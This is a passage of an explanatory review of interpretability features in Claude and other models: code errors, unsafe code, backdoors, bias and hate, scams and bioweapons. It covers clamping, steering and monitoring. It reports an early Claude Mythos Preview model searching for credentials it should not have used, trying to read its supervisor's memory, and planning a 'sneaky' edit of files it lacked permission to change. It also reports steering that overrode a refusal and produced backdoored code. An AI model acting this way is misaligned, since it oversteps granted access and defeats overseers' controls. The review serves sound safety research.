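| Python function that uses `rihgt` | No variable has that name | Yes |
| The same function in C | No variable has that name | Yes |
| The same function in Scheme | No variable has that name | Yes |
| English directions to "turn rihgt" | Spelling | No |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Division by zero | Yes |
| Request to repeat a message −1 times, in Python | Input makes no sense | Yes |

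The C and Scheme tests rule out a feature specific to Python. Scheme is a good choice because it looks very different from Python and C, with the operator before the numbers and brackets around each operation. The English test rules out a general detector of spelling mistakes. The last two tests contain no misspellings, so the feature isn't confined to typos in code.

The code error feature covers an unusually wide range of programming languages. The features found for basic Python syntax carry over somewhat to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The researchers suspected that more abstract features would cover more languages, but the code error feature was their only concrete example.

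In the final test in the table, the function receives −1. Python raises no error and prints the message zero times, so the feature is active on code that would run to the end. The feature apparently activates because nobody would sensibly ask for a message to be repeated a negative number of times. If so, it responds to conflicts with the code's evident purpose as well as to errors a computer would report.

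Its activating contexts are also broader than the label "bugs". They include array overflows, adding text to a number, writing to an invalid memory address, asserting that 1 equals 2, and programs that exit with a nonzero code, which is the standard way for a correct program to report a failure. Several of the published excerpts come from code that someone wrote to fail on purpose, with names such as `thisFunctionCrashes` and `hahahaICrash`. A better label would be "code that goes wrong, or reports that something has".

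Despite the names, the feature is unlikely to be responding to words about crashing, because the function in the `rihgt` test contains no words about failure.

The tests lack a useful control, which is code that spells the variable `rihgt` throughout and so contains a misspelling but no bug. If the feature stayed off on this code, its activity in the first three tests would be a response to the undefined variable, as its label implies. If it came on, some of that activity could be due to the odd spelling. The English test doesn't settle this, because it also changes the setting from an interpreter session to a conversation with an assistant.

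Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. The contexts listed for the code error feature also overlap with the subject of the unsafe code feature, since an array overflow is both a bug and a potential vulnerability. Templeton and colleagues don't report how active each feature is on the other's examples.

### Clamping the code error feature

The researchers clamped the feature in both directions. With the feature at 3× its maximum, they gave Claude a correct version of the addition function and asked for the result of adding 1 and 2. Claude produced an error message instead of the answer. The message has the right format but falsely states that Python can't add two whole numbers. It also refers to a file called `add.py`, although the code was typed directly into the interpreter. Clamping the feature seems to have made Claude produce an error,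 and Claude then invented the details.

The opposite test used the version with the bug. Claude normally predicts the right error message, that the name `rihgt` is not defined. With the feature clamped to −5× its maximum, it predicts the output 3, which the program would have printed without the bug. This result is more specific than a push towards cheerful output would give, because Claude had to work out the function's purpose and do the sum.

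In a third experiment, they kept the feature at −5× and added Python's `>>>` marker to the end of the prompt to indicate that a new line of code was coming. Claude then rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly. They call this behaviour delicate because it depends on details of the prompt, but they take it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and how the model handles bugs.

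These are some of the most convincing clamping results in the paper, because clamping the same direction up or down has opposite effects and we know what the right answer was. The code error feature was one of the five for which the paper's alternative to clamping gave no useful results.

However, setting the feature to −5× pushes the model into a state it doesn't reach in ordinary use, so it isn't the same as switching the feature off. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the experiment as ablating the feature, which would mean setting it to zero. That test would have been useful, because if Claude still reported the undefined name with the feature at zero, it could detect the bug by other means. *Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't report a result at zero for this feature.

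### Backdoors and hidden cameras

The appendix labels 34M/1385669 "Discussion of backdoors in code". The feature is also active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (which secretly record typing) and jewellery with a hidden USB drive. The unsafe code feature responds to pictures of people bypassing security measures. The dictionaries were trained only on text, but Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so the researchers could run its activity on an image through the same encoder.

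A hidden camera doesn't fit the description "a discussion of backdoors in code". The broader label "secret means of access to information" covers the cameras, recorders and keyloggers. It fits the jewellery less well, because a USB drive in a necklace doesn't let anyone spy on the wearer. "Things with a concealed function" covers all four kinds of image, as well as software backdoors.

This second label can be tested. If it is right, the feature should be active on a hollow book with banknotes inside, a bookcase that is really a door and a walking stick that hides a sword. It should be inactive on a stolen password, which gives secret access but isn't disguised as anything. If the results were reversed, the first label would be better.

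The broader label is probably more accurate, but the images are weak evidence for it. The researchers selected the image examples by hand, so readers can't tell how many pictures of disguised objects failed to activate the feature. Images are also very different from the dictionary's training data, and a feature could have a narrow meaning on text and a looser one on pictures. In ordinary web text, most discussion of backdoor-like concealed functions may well be about software, in which case the original label would describe most of what activates the feature.

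Clamping the feature causes Claude to write a program with a working backdoor, which fits both labels. Claude also includes helpful comments and gives parts of the program names that openly identify the backdoor. Anyone who wanted to sneak a backdoor past a reviewer would leave those out. The program reads like an example from a tutorial, as we might expect from a feature learned on text that discusses backdoors. The result shows that the feature can make Claude write about backdoors in the form of code, but not that it would be active if Claude were hiding one. The missing byte in the C program looks much more like real sabotage, since nothing in the program draws attention to it.

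### Why code allows sharper tests

Templeton and colleagues looked for sophisticated features in programming contexts because one can say precisely whether code is correct. A researcher can change `right` to `rihgt`, leave everything else alone, and run the program to confirm that it no longer works. The researcher can also write the same bug in another programming language to separate the error from the vocabulary around it.

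Social concepts don't have these advantages. Changing one word in a remark about immigrants may make it more hostile, less hostile or just odd. Reasonable readers will disagree about which, and there is no equivalent of an interpreter's error message to settle it.

The three code features differ in how well this works. Whether a program crashes is usually a matter of fact. Whether it is vulnerable depends on who can supply its input, so the same line may be safe in a private script and dangerous on a public website. Whether a remote access function is a backdoor depends on what its author intended and whom they told, so an administrator's maintenance tool and an intruder's backdoor can contain identical code. The paper reports many tests of the code error feature, fewer of the unsafe code feature and fewest of the backdoor feature.

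### Missed vulnerabilities and false alarms

None of these experiments measures sensitivity, so we don't know what share of real vulnerabilities activate 1M/570621, or what share of bugs activate 1M/1013764. If many features represent different kinds of error, as the paper suggests, then any one of them would miss many errors.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* uses the code error feature to illustrate the opposite problem. It argues that a safety system that shuts down an AI when this feature is active too often would raise too many false alarms, because the feature is also active on things that aren't errors. Raising the activation required for an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss real errors.

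Suppose Claude writes 100,000 functions, of which 1,000 are vulnerable. An alarm that catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and goes off on 5% of the safe ones would produce 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. With a higher threshold, it might catch 50% of the vulnerable functions and go off on 0.5% of the safe ones. About half of its alarms would then be correct, but it would miss 500 vulnerable functions.

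The post's argument is sound in principle, but its evidence comes from Anthropic's graph of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose weaker activations often have little to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues published no such graph for the code error feature, so its false alarm rate could be higher or lower.

Error rates would be easier to measure for code than for almost anything else on Anthropic's list, because open-source projects keep public records of their security fixes. Researchers could collect thousands of vulnerable functions along with the repaired versions, run both through the model, and count how often the feature is active on each. The sample would be somewhat biased towards flaws that people are good at finding, but it would still give an estimate of how often the feature is inactive on vulnerable code and how often it is active on repaired code.

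### Risky code in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has since begun to report on features in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a feature for "unsafe and risky code", from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

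The researchers studied this feature in a real coding session with an early version of the model. A user had asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched for credentials in places where it should not have looked, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The unsafe code feature was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

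This evidence comes from a model choosing its own actions during a task, whereas the activating contexts in the 2024 examples were passages from public datasets. The Mythos Preview researchers also reran the session many times from the same point and measured how often the model kept searching. Templeton and colleagues had compared single outputs.

The researchers then steered the model's activity along the feature's direction. Strong positive steering suppressed the search for credentials, and the model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. If the feature simply caused unsafe behaviour, the model should have searched harder. Negative steering also reduced the search, but without the refusals, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means.

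In some other sessions, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and stronger amplification then made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Moderate amplification would make the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to take it, while stronger amplification would make its badness prominent enough to trigger a refusal.

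To support this explanation, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for various emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The cosine similarity was only 0.13, so the directions are almost at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically have a similarity much closer to zero, so the overlap is probably real but small. The switch from action to refusal is stronger evidence for the explanation than this overlap.

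The system card also mentions features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware. These were active while an early version of the model planned a way to edit files it didn't have permission to change, which it described as "sneaky". Clamping the backdoor feature in 2024 had produced something like a labelled teaching example, whereas these similar features were active without any clamping while the model worked out how to get round a real restriction.

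The 2024 and 2026 unsafe code features are different features, from different models and layers. Their amplification strengths are not comparable, because Anthropic measured the later ones against the typical length of the residual stream rather than the feature's highest activation. The tasks also differ, and a model has much more reason to refuse a search for someone's credentials than a request for a short C program. Still, amplifying these two features had opposite effects even though their labels are nearly the same. Templeton and colleagues had warned about this kind of mismatch between the contexts that activate a feature and the effects of amplifying it.

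## Gender bias, racism and slur features

Templeton and colleagues discuss one bias feature in detail, 34M/24442848, which they call "gender bias awareness". The name could mean that the feature is active on text that is biased about gender, text that points out such bias, or text with facts about how many men and women do a particular job.

### What activates the gender bias awareness feature

The five excerpts that Templeton and colleagues print are mostly factual. One says that the United States has about ten female nurses for every male nurse. Another says that most schoolteachers are women and most professors are men. A third mentions a white-collar career that employs more women than men. In the fourth, a writer considers which pronoun to use for a dental hygienist and leans towards "she", because over 90% of hygienists are women. The fifth connects a job's low pay with its history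 as women's work.

All five excerpts mention the gender make-up of an occupation, and only the one about pay comes close to a complaint about bias. The paper also describes the feature as active on text about professional gender disparities, and this description fits the excerpts better than the feature's name does.

Testing the feature on three short texts could show which interpretation is right. A feature for the gender make-up of jobs should be active on a report that accountancy employs equal numbers of men and women, a feature for awareness of bias on a story about a manager who never promotes women, and a feature for bias itself on a joke about women drivers. The authors don't report a test like this.

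The researchers tested the feature's effect by asking Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without clamping, Claude offered five completions, three with "she" and two with "he". With the feature clamped to 5× its maximum, Claude said the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun and gave examples with "she" and "her". It explained that women have historically dominated nursing, added that there are many male nurses, and called the choice of pronoun an example of how stereotypes influence people's thinking.

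This answer contains both the stereotype and a criticism of it, so it seems to support two of the three readings, but the third explains it at least as well. Someone with the ten-to-one ratio in mind would probably write "she" and then mention the ratio, much as the writer of the hygienist excerpt did.

Five months later, Durmus and colleagues (2024) published another run of the same prompt in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. At a strength of 5, Claude again chose "she" and mentioned the history of nursing, but it called the pronoun a common convention and didn't mention stereotypes, so it lacked the part of the first answer that best supported the word "awareness". The answer without steering had also changed, with five female completions out of six. One pair of outputs therefore doesn't reliably show how far the feature shifts Claude's pronouns.

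At a strength of 12, Claude ignored both the nurse and the request, and wrote instead about how women have long dominated elementary teaching and about efforts to bring in more men. We would expect a feature for the gender make-up of jobs to cause this drift from one occupation to another.

The paper's alternative method, which steers Claude using a direction computed from one or two example texts, worked about as well as clamping for the gender feature and one other. The dictionary therefore wasn't essential for steering Claude in this way.

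### Labels that mix a topic with an attitude

The May 2024 appendix omits 34M/24442848 but includes four other features about gender and a larger group about racism, religion and abusive language. The table shortens their labels and lists each label's subject separately from any attitude the label specifies.

| Feature | Subject in the label | Attitude in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/3104705 | Whether women should hold positions of power | None |
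| 34M/1614120 | Gender roles, especially working mothers | None |
| 34M/13259199 | Traits and roles as inherently masculine or feminine | Stereotyping |
| 34M/29046097 | Women's capabilities and achievements | Often favourable to women |
| 34M/30611751 | Muslims and Islam associated with terrorism | Unclear |
| 34M/10007592 | Ethnic and religious groups | Racist or hateful |
| 34M/13890342 | Crime | Racist |
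| 34M/3336924 | Racial and ethnic slurs | Hostile wording |
| 34M/18759140 | Slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity | Hostile wording |
| 34M/27216484 | Minority groups and religions, among other targets | Insulting |
| 34M/31693159 | Profanity and obscenity | None towards any group |
| 34M/27803518 | Violence, extremism, hatred and threats | None |

The first two labels would fit both a sermon against women in government and a speech in favour of them. If either feature is active on both, suppressing it to make a model less sexist might also affect the model's ability to argue for equality. The heading "Bias and misinformation" doesn't show which attitude a feature represents either, since it lists a feature for favourable comparisons of women with men beside features for racist views.

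Rewording a feature's label can also add an attitude to what it describes. In May, the label for 34M/13259199 described text that treats certain behaviours, traits and roles as inherently masculine or feminine. Durmus and colleagues shorten it to "Gender stereotypes, sexist beliefs". A textbook chapter about stereotypes fits "gender stereotypes" but not "sexist beliefs".

### Racist claims, slurs and religious stereotypes

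The distinction between expressing an attitude and mentioning it matters more for the racism features, because so much writing about racism condemns it. The label for 34M/10007592 describes "Expressions of" racist or hateful views, which suggests hostile text. The label for 34M/30611751 describes "References to" Muslims being associated with terrorism, which could appear in news reports of an attack, complaints about how newspapers portray Muslims, or hateful forum posts.

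One of the two slur features covers racial and ethnic slurs, particularly one for Black people, and the other covers slurs against gay and transgender people. The same slur can appear in an insult, a court report, a song lyric or a dictionary entry, so a feature that tracks the word would be highly specific to slurs but poor at detecting hatred.

Work on gender suggests that this simple kind of feature can look more impressive than it is. A method called SHIFT removes unwanted features from a classifier. In one test, removing gender features made a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies less biased. A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this task is too simple to validate the method, because features tied to specific tokens are enough to succeed at it. Biographies are full of gendered words such as "she"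 and "his", whereas hateful text may contain no slurs.

Racist claims about crime often consist of ordinary words, or of a real statistic followed by a false conclusion, so the feature for such claims, 34M/13890342, would be more useful than a slur feature if its label is accurate. We would need to know whether it is also active on criminologists' rebuttals of these claims, and how it responds to milder versions. The paper reports that weaker activations of hateful features can mark subtler discrimination, which is encouraging, but it limits this to "some cases" and doesn't name the features.

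### Clamping a hate feature to 20 times its maximum

Templeton and colleagues report that clamping the more hateful features makes Claude produce hateful text. In one case, they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20× its maximum, and Claude alternated between writing racist tirades and condemning itself for them. It called itself a "deplorable bot" and concluded that it should be removed from the internet. The paper doesn't give the feature's ID, so it could be any of several entries in the table.

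The researchers caution that the result doesn't mean Claude would write racist text in normal use, and compare the experiment to forcing the model to do something its training taught it to resist. They found the output unnerving, partly because the model's self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

A more ordinary explanation for the alternation is that, once the clamped feature has produced a few hateful sentences, Claude is continuing a conversation in which the assistant has just been racist, and its training has taught it to condemn racism. It then returns to hateful text because the feature is still clamped. The alternation needn't involve anything more than a conflict between these two influences on the output.

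Alternatively, the feature itself might promote both halves. Hateful posts online often attract angry replies, so a feature learned from such pages could represent the whole exchange. Anthropic later suggested something similar about an unsafe code feature, which it thought represents both a risky action and its badness.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inserting the hateful sentences into the assistant's side of a new conversation and letting Claude continue with no clamping. If Claude condemned them just as strongly, its safety training would be enough to explain the self-criticism. If it didn't, the clamped feature would probably be contributing.

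### Anthropic's October 2024 test of bias features

These examples come from individual outputs that researchers chose to publish. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic tried to measure such effects by changing the strength of each of 29 features from the 34M dictionary and giving Claude 3 Sonnet the same tests every time. Only four of the 29 also appear in the May appendix.

Durmus and colleagues list all 29 features, which cover age, gender, discrimination, disability, ethnicity, political ideologies, neutrality, agreement and refusal. A few, such as one for Asian food and restaurants, have no obvious connection with bias.

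The main test of bias was BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which covers nine kinds of social bias with multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions can't be answered from the passage that comes with them. For example, a model might be told only that a 22-year-old and a 70-year-old both applied for a job, then asked which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model that tends to pick the 70-year-old gets a higher bias score for age.

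The researchers also used a second set of questions to ask for opinions on abortion and immigration. To check whether steering damaged the model, they used MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research. They sampled ten answers to every question, so the results are somewhat noisy.

The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Claude's accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA stayed close to normal between −5 and 5, the usable range, and fell sharply beyond it. They were surprised that this range was much the same for all 29 features. The nurse example was at the edge of the range. The hate example, at 20×, was far outside it, so the steering had probably damaged the model in other ways too when Claude wrote that response.

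The table shows the main effects Anthropic reports from increasing the steering factor from −5 to 5. Anthropic gives the changes as percentages, but they are probably percentage points, because it describes a fall from 25% to almost zero as a 25% decrease.

| Feature steered | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13 |
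| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigration-specific feature | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | about −25 |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
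| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 (from 32% to 50%) |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 |

The result in the first row doesn't fit the name "gender bias awareness", since a model that is more aware of gender bias ought to show less of it. Anthropic suggests that steering might make Claude overemphasise gender, which the benchmark then counts as bias. Anthropic also points out that a feature's label describes the topic of the texts that activate it, and that a feature for discrimination needn't increase or decrease discrimination.

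A feature for the gender make-up of jobs would explain the first row. If the feature made Claude represent the gender ratio in nursing more strongly, Claude would be more likely to guess that an unidentified nurse is a woman, and BBQ penalises such guesses. But this wouldn't explain why the age score rose even more. Perhaps the feature also makes Claude more likely to reason about individuals from the averages of any group they belong to. Claude's overall BBQ bias score did rise with this feature, which fits this explanation, but the increases for gender and age may account for much of that rise.

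The method could also have contributed. The researchers steered Claude both while it read the question and while it answered, so the feature may have changed how Claude understood the passage. They list this as something to fix.

### Effects outside the labelled topic

The abortion feature had over five times as much effect on immigration answers as the immigration feature (34M/24676708), which is the only one of the 29 features that concerns immigration. Its label describes the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. Based on the labels, we would have expected the immigration feature to have the larger effect.

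An effect on the topic a feature is named for is called on-target, and an effect on anything else is off-target. An off-target effect isn't always a defect in the feature. In American politics, people who oppose abortion are more likely to want less immigration, and a model trained on their writing would learn the association. Anthropic suggests that such correlations may explain the results.

Prompts had similar side effects. Durmus and colleagues told Claude to adopt one of five positions on abortion and then asked it about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% for a prompt that generally supported abortion rights to 51.45% for one that generally opposed abortion. The share didn't rise steadily with opposition to abortion, since the prompt that strongly supported abortion rights gave 40.85%, compared with 34.2% for the one that expressed mixed feelings.

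Prompts shifted answers on the intended topic at least as much as features did. With prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83%, a wider spread than the 50 points from steering the abortion feature. The comparison was limited, but it gives little reason to steer with a feature when a sentence of instructions would work.

An effect can also look off-target when it isn't, as with the political neutrality feature. This feature made Claude's answers on abortion more conservative, but only up to 50%, where a neutral model should be when choosing between two sides. The study doesn't report the end point for immigration, so we can't tell whether that increase brought Claude to the middle or past it.

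### Two features that lowered bias broadly

The most promising results came from features that aren't about any social group. Steering "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple Perspectives" upwards tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, "Multiple Perspectives" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. If those are percentage points and the nine categories count equally, age and disability account for about 2.7 points of the overall drop, so the reduction is broad but very uneven.

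A model can lower its BBQ bias score by answering "We can't tell" more often, but that answer is correct only when the passage lacks the information. The neutrality feature slightly reduced BBQ accuracy, as we would expect if it made Claude give that answer more often whether or not the passage contained the information. "Multiple Perspectives" kept accuracy steady, so this explanation fits less well there, and the feature is the better candidate for practical use.

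Anthropic tested these features only with multiple-choice questions. A feature that makes Claude's answers about job applicants more balanced might also make it present both sides of a dispute that has only one reasonable side, and the BBQ benchmark wouldn't detect that.

### Did the labels predict the effects?

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had seen no evidence of features whose effects diverged from the contexts that activated them. By October, Anthropic had reported a "disconnect" between features' contexts and effects, and one of its main examples was the gender feature that the May paper had used to illustrate bias.

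The feature labels predicted the topic of an effect fairly well. The gender feature changed gender bias, and the abortion feature changed opinions on abortion. Labels predicted the direction of an effect when they named a stance, such as "anti-abortion", but not when they named an awareness or a subject. They were worst at predicting how far an effect would spread. These findings come from results the researchers selected for discussion, so they don't give a success rate for labels in general.

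Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation for the mismatch and a partial remedy. They distinguish input features, which track what the model is reading, from output features, which change what it writes. To find the words a feature promotes, they project its direction directly onto the model's vocabulary and take the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures what happens to the listed tokens when the feature is amplified. It starts from

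$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the most likely listed token among the model's predictions, $p$ is that token's probability, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without amplification.

In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated the word "school". A feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced coherent sentences about hair. Choosing which feature to amplify by looking at the texts that activate it would have favoured the "primary" feature.

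Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and measured steering on an existing benchmark. The scores at two layers were 0.546 and 0.470, roughly three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's creators had reported for sparse autoencoder features. Arad and colleagues' own scores without the filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for most of the gain at the first layer but only about a quarter of it at the second. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

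Input features were most common in Gemma's early layers and output features in its late layers, while features in the middle scored low on both measures. This is relevant to Claude because Anthropic's three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries cover the middle of the model. However, Claude may differ from Gemma, and the output score only counts specific words. A feature that made a model more prejudiced without favouring any particular word would score low but still matter a great deal.

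Other work suggests that a feature's effect can depend on how strongly researchers amplify it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature that responded most strongly to a chatbot's disclaimers that it is only an AI. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, included such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. As the researchers amplified the feature, the disclaimers eventually disappeared, and at an intermediate strength the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. Gemma used a collective "we" when they pushed a similar feature in the negative direction.

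We don't know how common such switches are. The researchers checked the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other clean example, which they attribute to Qwen's writing having already broken down at the strengths required. They also found that standard checks for repetition can miss such breakdowns, passing outputs even when their variety of vocabulary had fallen to a third of its normal level. A single striking output at 20×, like Claude's alternating hatred and remorse, is therefore weak evidence of what a feature does at other strengths.

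*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that steering also had off-target effects on a model's reports on medical scans. Around 35% of cases showed no visible change, 27.4% showed both intended and unintended changes, and unintended changes outnumbered intended ones overall.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose features in advance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering, and recommends including similar features that feature splitting has separated. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), how densely other features crowded around a feature's direction helped predict how easily that feature could change a model's refusals. The rank correlation had a magnitude of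 about 0.44 across 89 features, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The study left off-target effects to future work.

Suppressing several features at once can damage unrelated tasks. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three Qwen features that seemed to concern philosophy and wonder, unrelated tasks stayed intact, but suppressing all three filled recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholder words. Random changes of the same size rarely did this. Someone who suppressed every hate feature in a dictionary would need to check for similar damage, even if each feature had passed a test alone.

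### Bias in features with harmless labels

A model's bias can involve features that aren't about bias, so a search for labels such as "racism" and "sexism" can miss it. For example, in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for the Gemma 2 features that best predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In both models they tested, the best predictor was a feature for references to African Americans, which sounds like an ordinary topic feature.

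On the clinical notes, the feature was active on "Black" and "African-American", and also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. When the researchers amplified it and asked whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger. Amplifying features for white patients changed the share by −0.01 and 0.09. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

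The researchers chose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent, so the figures don't show how much the feature affects an ordinary assessment. The contrast with the features for white patients is stronger evidence. It suggests that the association between Black patients and violence is part of how these models represent race. A list of hate features would not have included this association.

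The general labels also fitted medical text badly. A feature publicly labeled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on text about heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace recommend writing new labels for each domain. For bias, this would mean checking what a feature for an ethnic group responds to in loan applications or police reports before trusting a label based on web pages.

A model's output can also be biased because a feature is absent, even when no feature for sexism is active. *Micro-experiment*, an informal study of Gemma-2-2B, examined how the model chooses between "man" and "woman" as the next word. Slightly suppressing the features related to women switched its answer from "woman" to "man", but suppressing the features related to men much more strongly didn't cause the opposite switch. The author concludes that the model treats people as male by default and needs active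 features to depart from that. A quick check suggested that the default varied by language, with male defaults in German and French and a female default in Spanish.

Even so, features might be a better target than neurons for removing bias. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), switching off individual neurons associated with stereotypes barely reduced stereotyping in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, two openly available language models. The paper attributes this to superposition and proposes using sparse autoencoder features instead, but doesn't test the proposal.

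Ahsan and Wallace had already tried something similar for race. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, then set the feature for African Americans to zero and asked again. They compared this with telling the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Share of Black patients, unchanged model | With the instruction | With the feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
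| Gestational hypertension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Removing the feature reduced bias more than the instruction did for all three conditions. But the researchers describe the task as somewhat contrived, and a hospital is more likely to ask a model about real patients than to have it invent them. When the models assessed risks from real clinical notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

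## Scam, crime and weapons features

In their main text, Templeton and colleagues give the IDs of two features for criminal or dangerous content: a scam email feature (34M/15460472) and a biological weapons feature (34M/25499719). The appendix labels both features differently, in less alarming terms. Anyone who wants to use either feature to detect such content has to work out which description is right.

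### Scams and spam

The appendix label for 34M/15460472, "Contents of scam/spam emails", covers both scams, which are attempts to cheat someone, and spam, which is unrequested mail sent in bulk. Many emails are both, but plenty are only one.

| Text | Scam? | Spam? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from a supposed prince, sent to a million addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Forged invoice sent to one company's accountant | Yes | No |
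| Unrequested advertisement for real shoes | No | Yes |
| Bank's letter warning a customer about forged invoices | No | No |

A bank that used a spam feature to detect fraud would flag the shoe advertisement and miss the forged invoice, which would probably cost its victim more than any other email in the table. A shop that used Claude to write its advertisements would get constant false alarms from the same feature.

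The web version of the paper, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows five excerpts that activate the feature. Three are written like the familiar scam letter from a stranger who has a fortune to move. At least two of these are probably jokes, because they follow usernames in what looks like a forum discussion. The other two excerpts come from chat logs, where one person calls a message a bit "spammy" and another mentions someone who keeps emailing about how to get millions of dollars.

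"Scam" fits the excerpts better than "spam" because none of them is ordinary advertising. But the feature is evidently active on text that sounds like a scam or mentions one, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. It might well be active on the bank's warning letter, and on Claude's reply to a user who asks whether a suspicious email is genuine.

The researchers also asked Claude to write an email asking someone to send the user money. Claude refused on the grounds that this would be unethical and potentially illegal. When they clamped the feature to 10× its maximum, Claude wrote the email, with the subject line "Urgent Request for Funds". In it, the sender blames unforeseen circumstances, asks for a transfer of $1,000,000 and promises to repay it with interest.

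The feature did override Claude's harmlessness training, as Templeton and colleagues say, but Claude's refusal was a mistake, since students often ask their parents for money. The result doesn't show that the feature could get Claude to help with a clearly fraudulent request.

It is also hard to tell how much of the email is due to the feature, because any email that answered this request would ask for money. The urgency, vague hardship and absurd sum all fit a scam, but the email doesn't impersonate anyone or promise a prize. A request unrelated to money, such as an email to move a meeting to Thursday, would be a better test. If the clamped model turned that into a plea for funds, the feature would clearly be responsible. The strength is another reason for caution, because 10× is well outside the usable range that Anthropic later found for other features from this dictionary.

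### Biological weapons

The main text describes feature 34M/25499719 as related to the production of biological weapons, and the heading above its excerpts is "Developing biological weapons". The appendix labels it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons".

A detector for weapons production should go off when someone asks for help making a weapon. A detector for discussion of weapons threats would also go off for a journalist, a student of international relations or a civil servant planning hospital capacity. These people far outnumber those who want to make a weapon, so nearly all of its alarms would be false. It might also miss the most dangerous requests, because someone with real expertise could ask a narrow laboratory question without mentioning weapons, terrorism or threats.

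The five published excerpts are more consistent with the appendix. They discuss why disease-causing agents might appeal to an attacker, how hard such agents are to detect, and how many of them could serve as weapons. One reads like a public health leaflet. All describe biological weapons as dangerous, and none explains how to make them.

The biological weapons feature might still respond to instructions for making such weapons, just as the security vulnerability feature responds to flaws in code as well as to discussion of them. Templeton and colleagues don't report testing this or clamping the feature, which is understandable because a successful demonstration would contain dangerous information.

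### Drugs, explosives and terrorism

The appendix has 25 entries on crime and weapons of mass destruction. Some of their labels describe text that comes closer to helping someone commit a crime than others do, as these examples show.

| What the label describes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Making something | Illegal drugs (34M/33413594); weapons or drugs (1M/271068) |
| How easy weapons are to obtain or build | 34M/30013579 |
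| Planning a terrorist attack | 1M/411804 |
| Worry about terrorism or other attacks | 1M/602330 |
| Armed groups or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction | 34M/25358058 |
| Substances | Ingredients of illegal drugs and explosives (34M/31076473); hazardous chemicals in general (34M/5454502) |
| A disease | Smallpox (34M/24325130) |

Only a few of the 25 labels describe how something is made. A feature for smallpox would be active on a history of vaccination, and a feature for hazardous chemicals would be active on the safety instructions for oven cleaner. These features would be useless as detectors on their own, but they could still contribute to a detector in combination with others.

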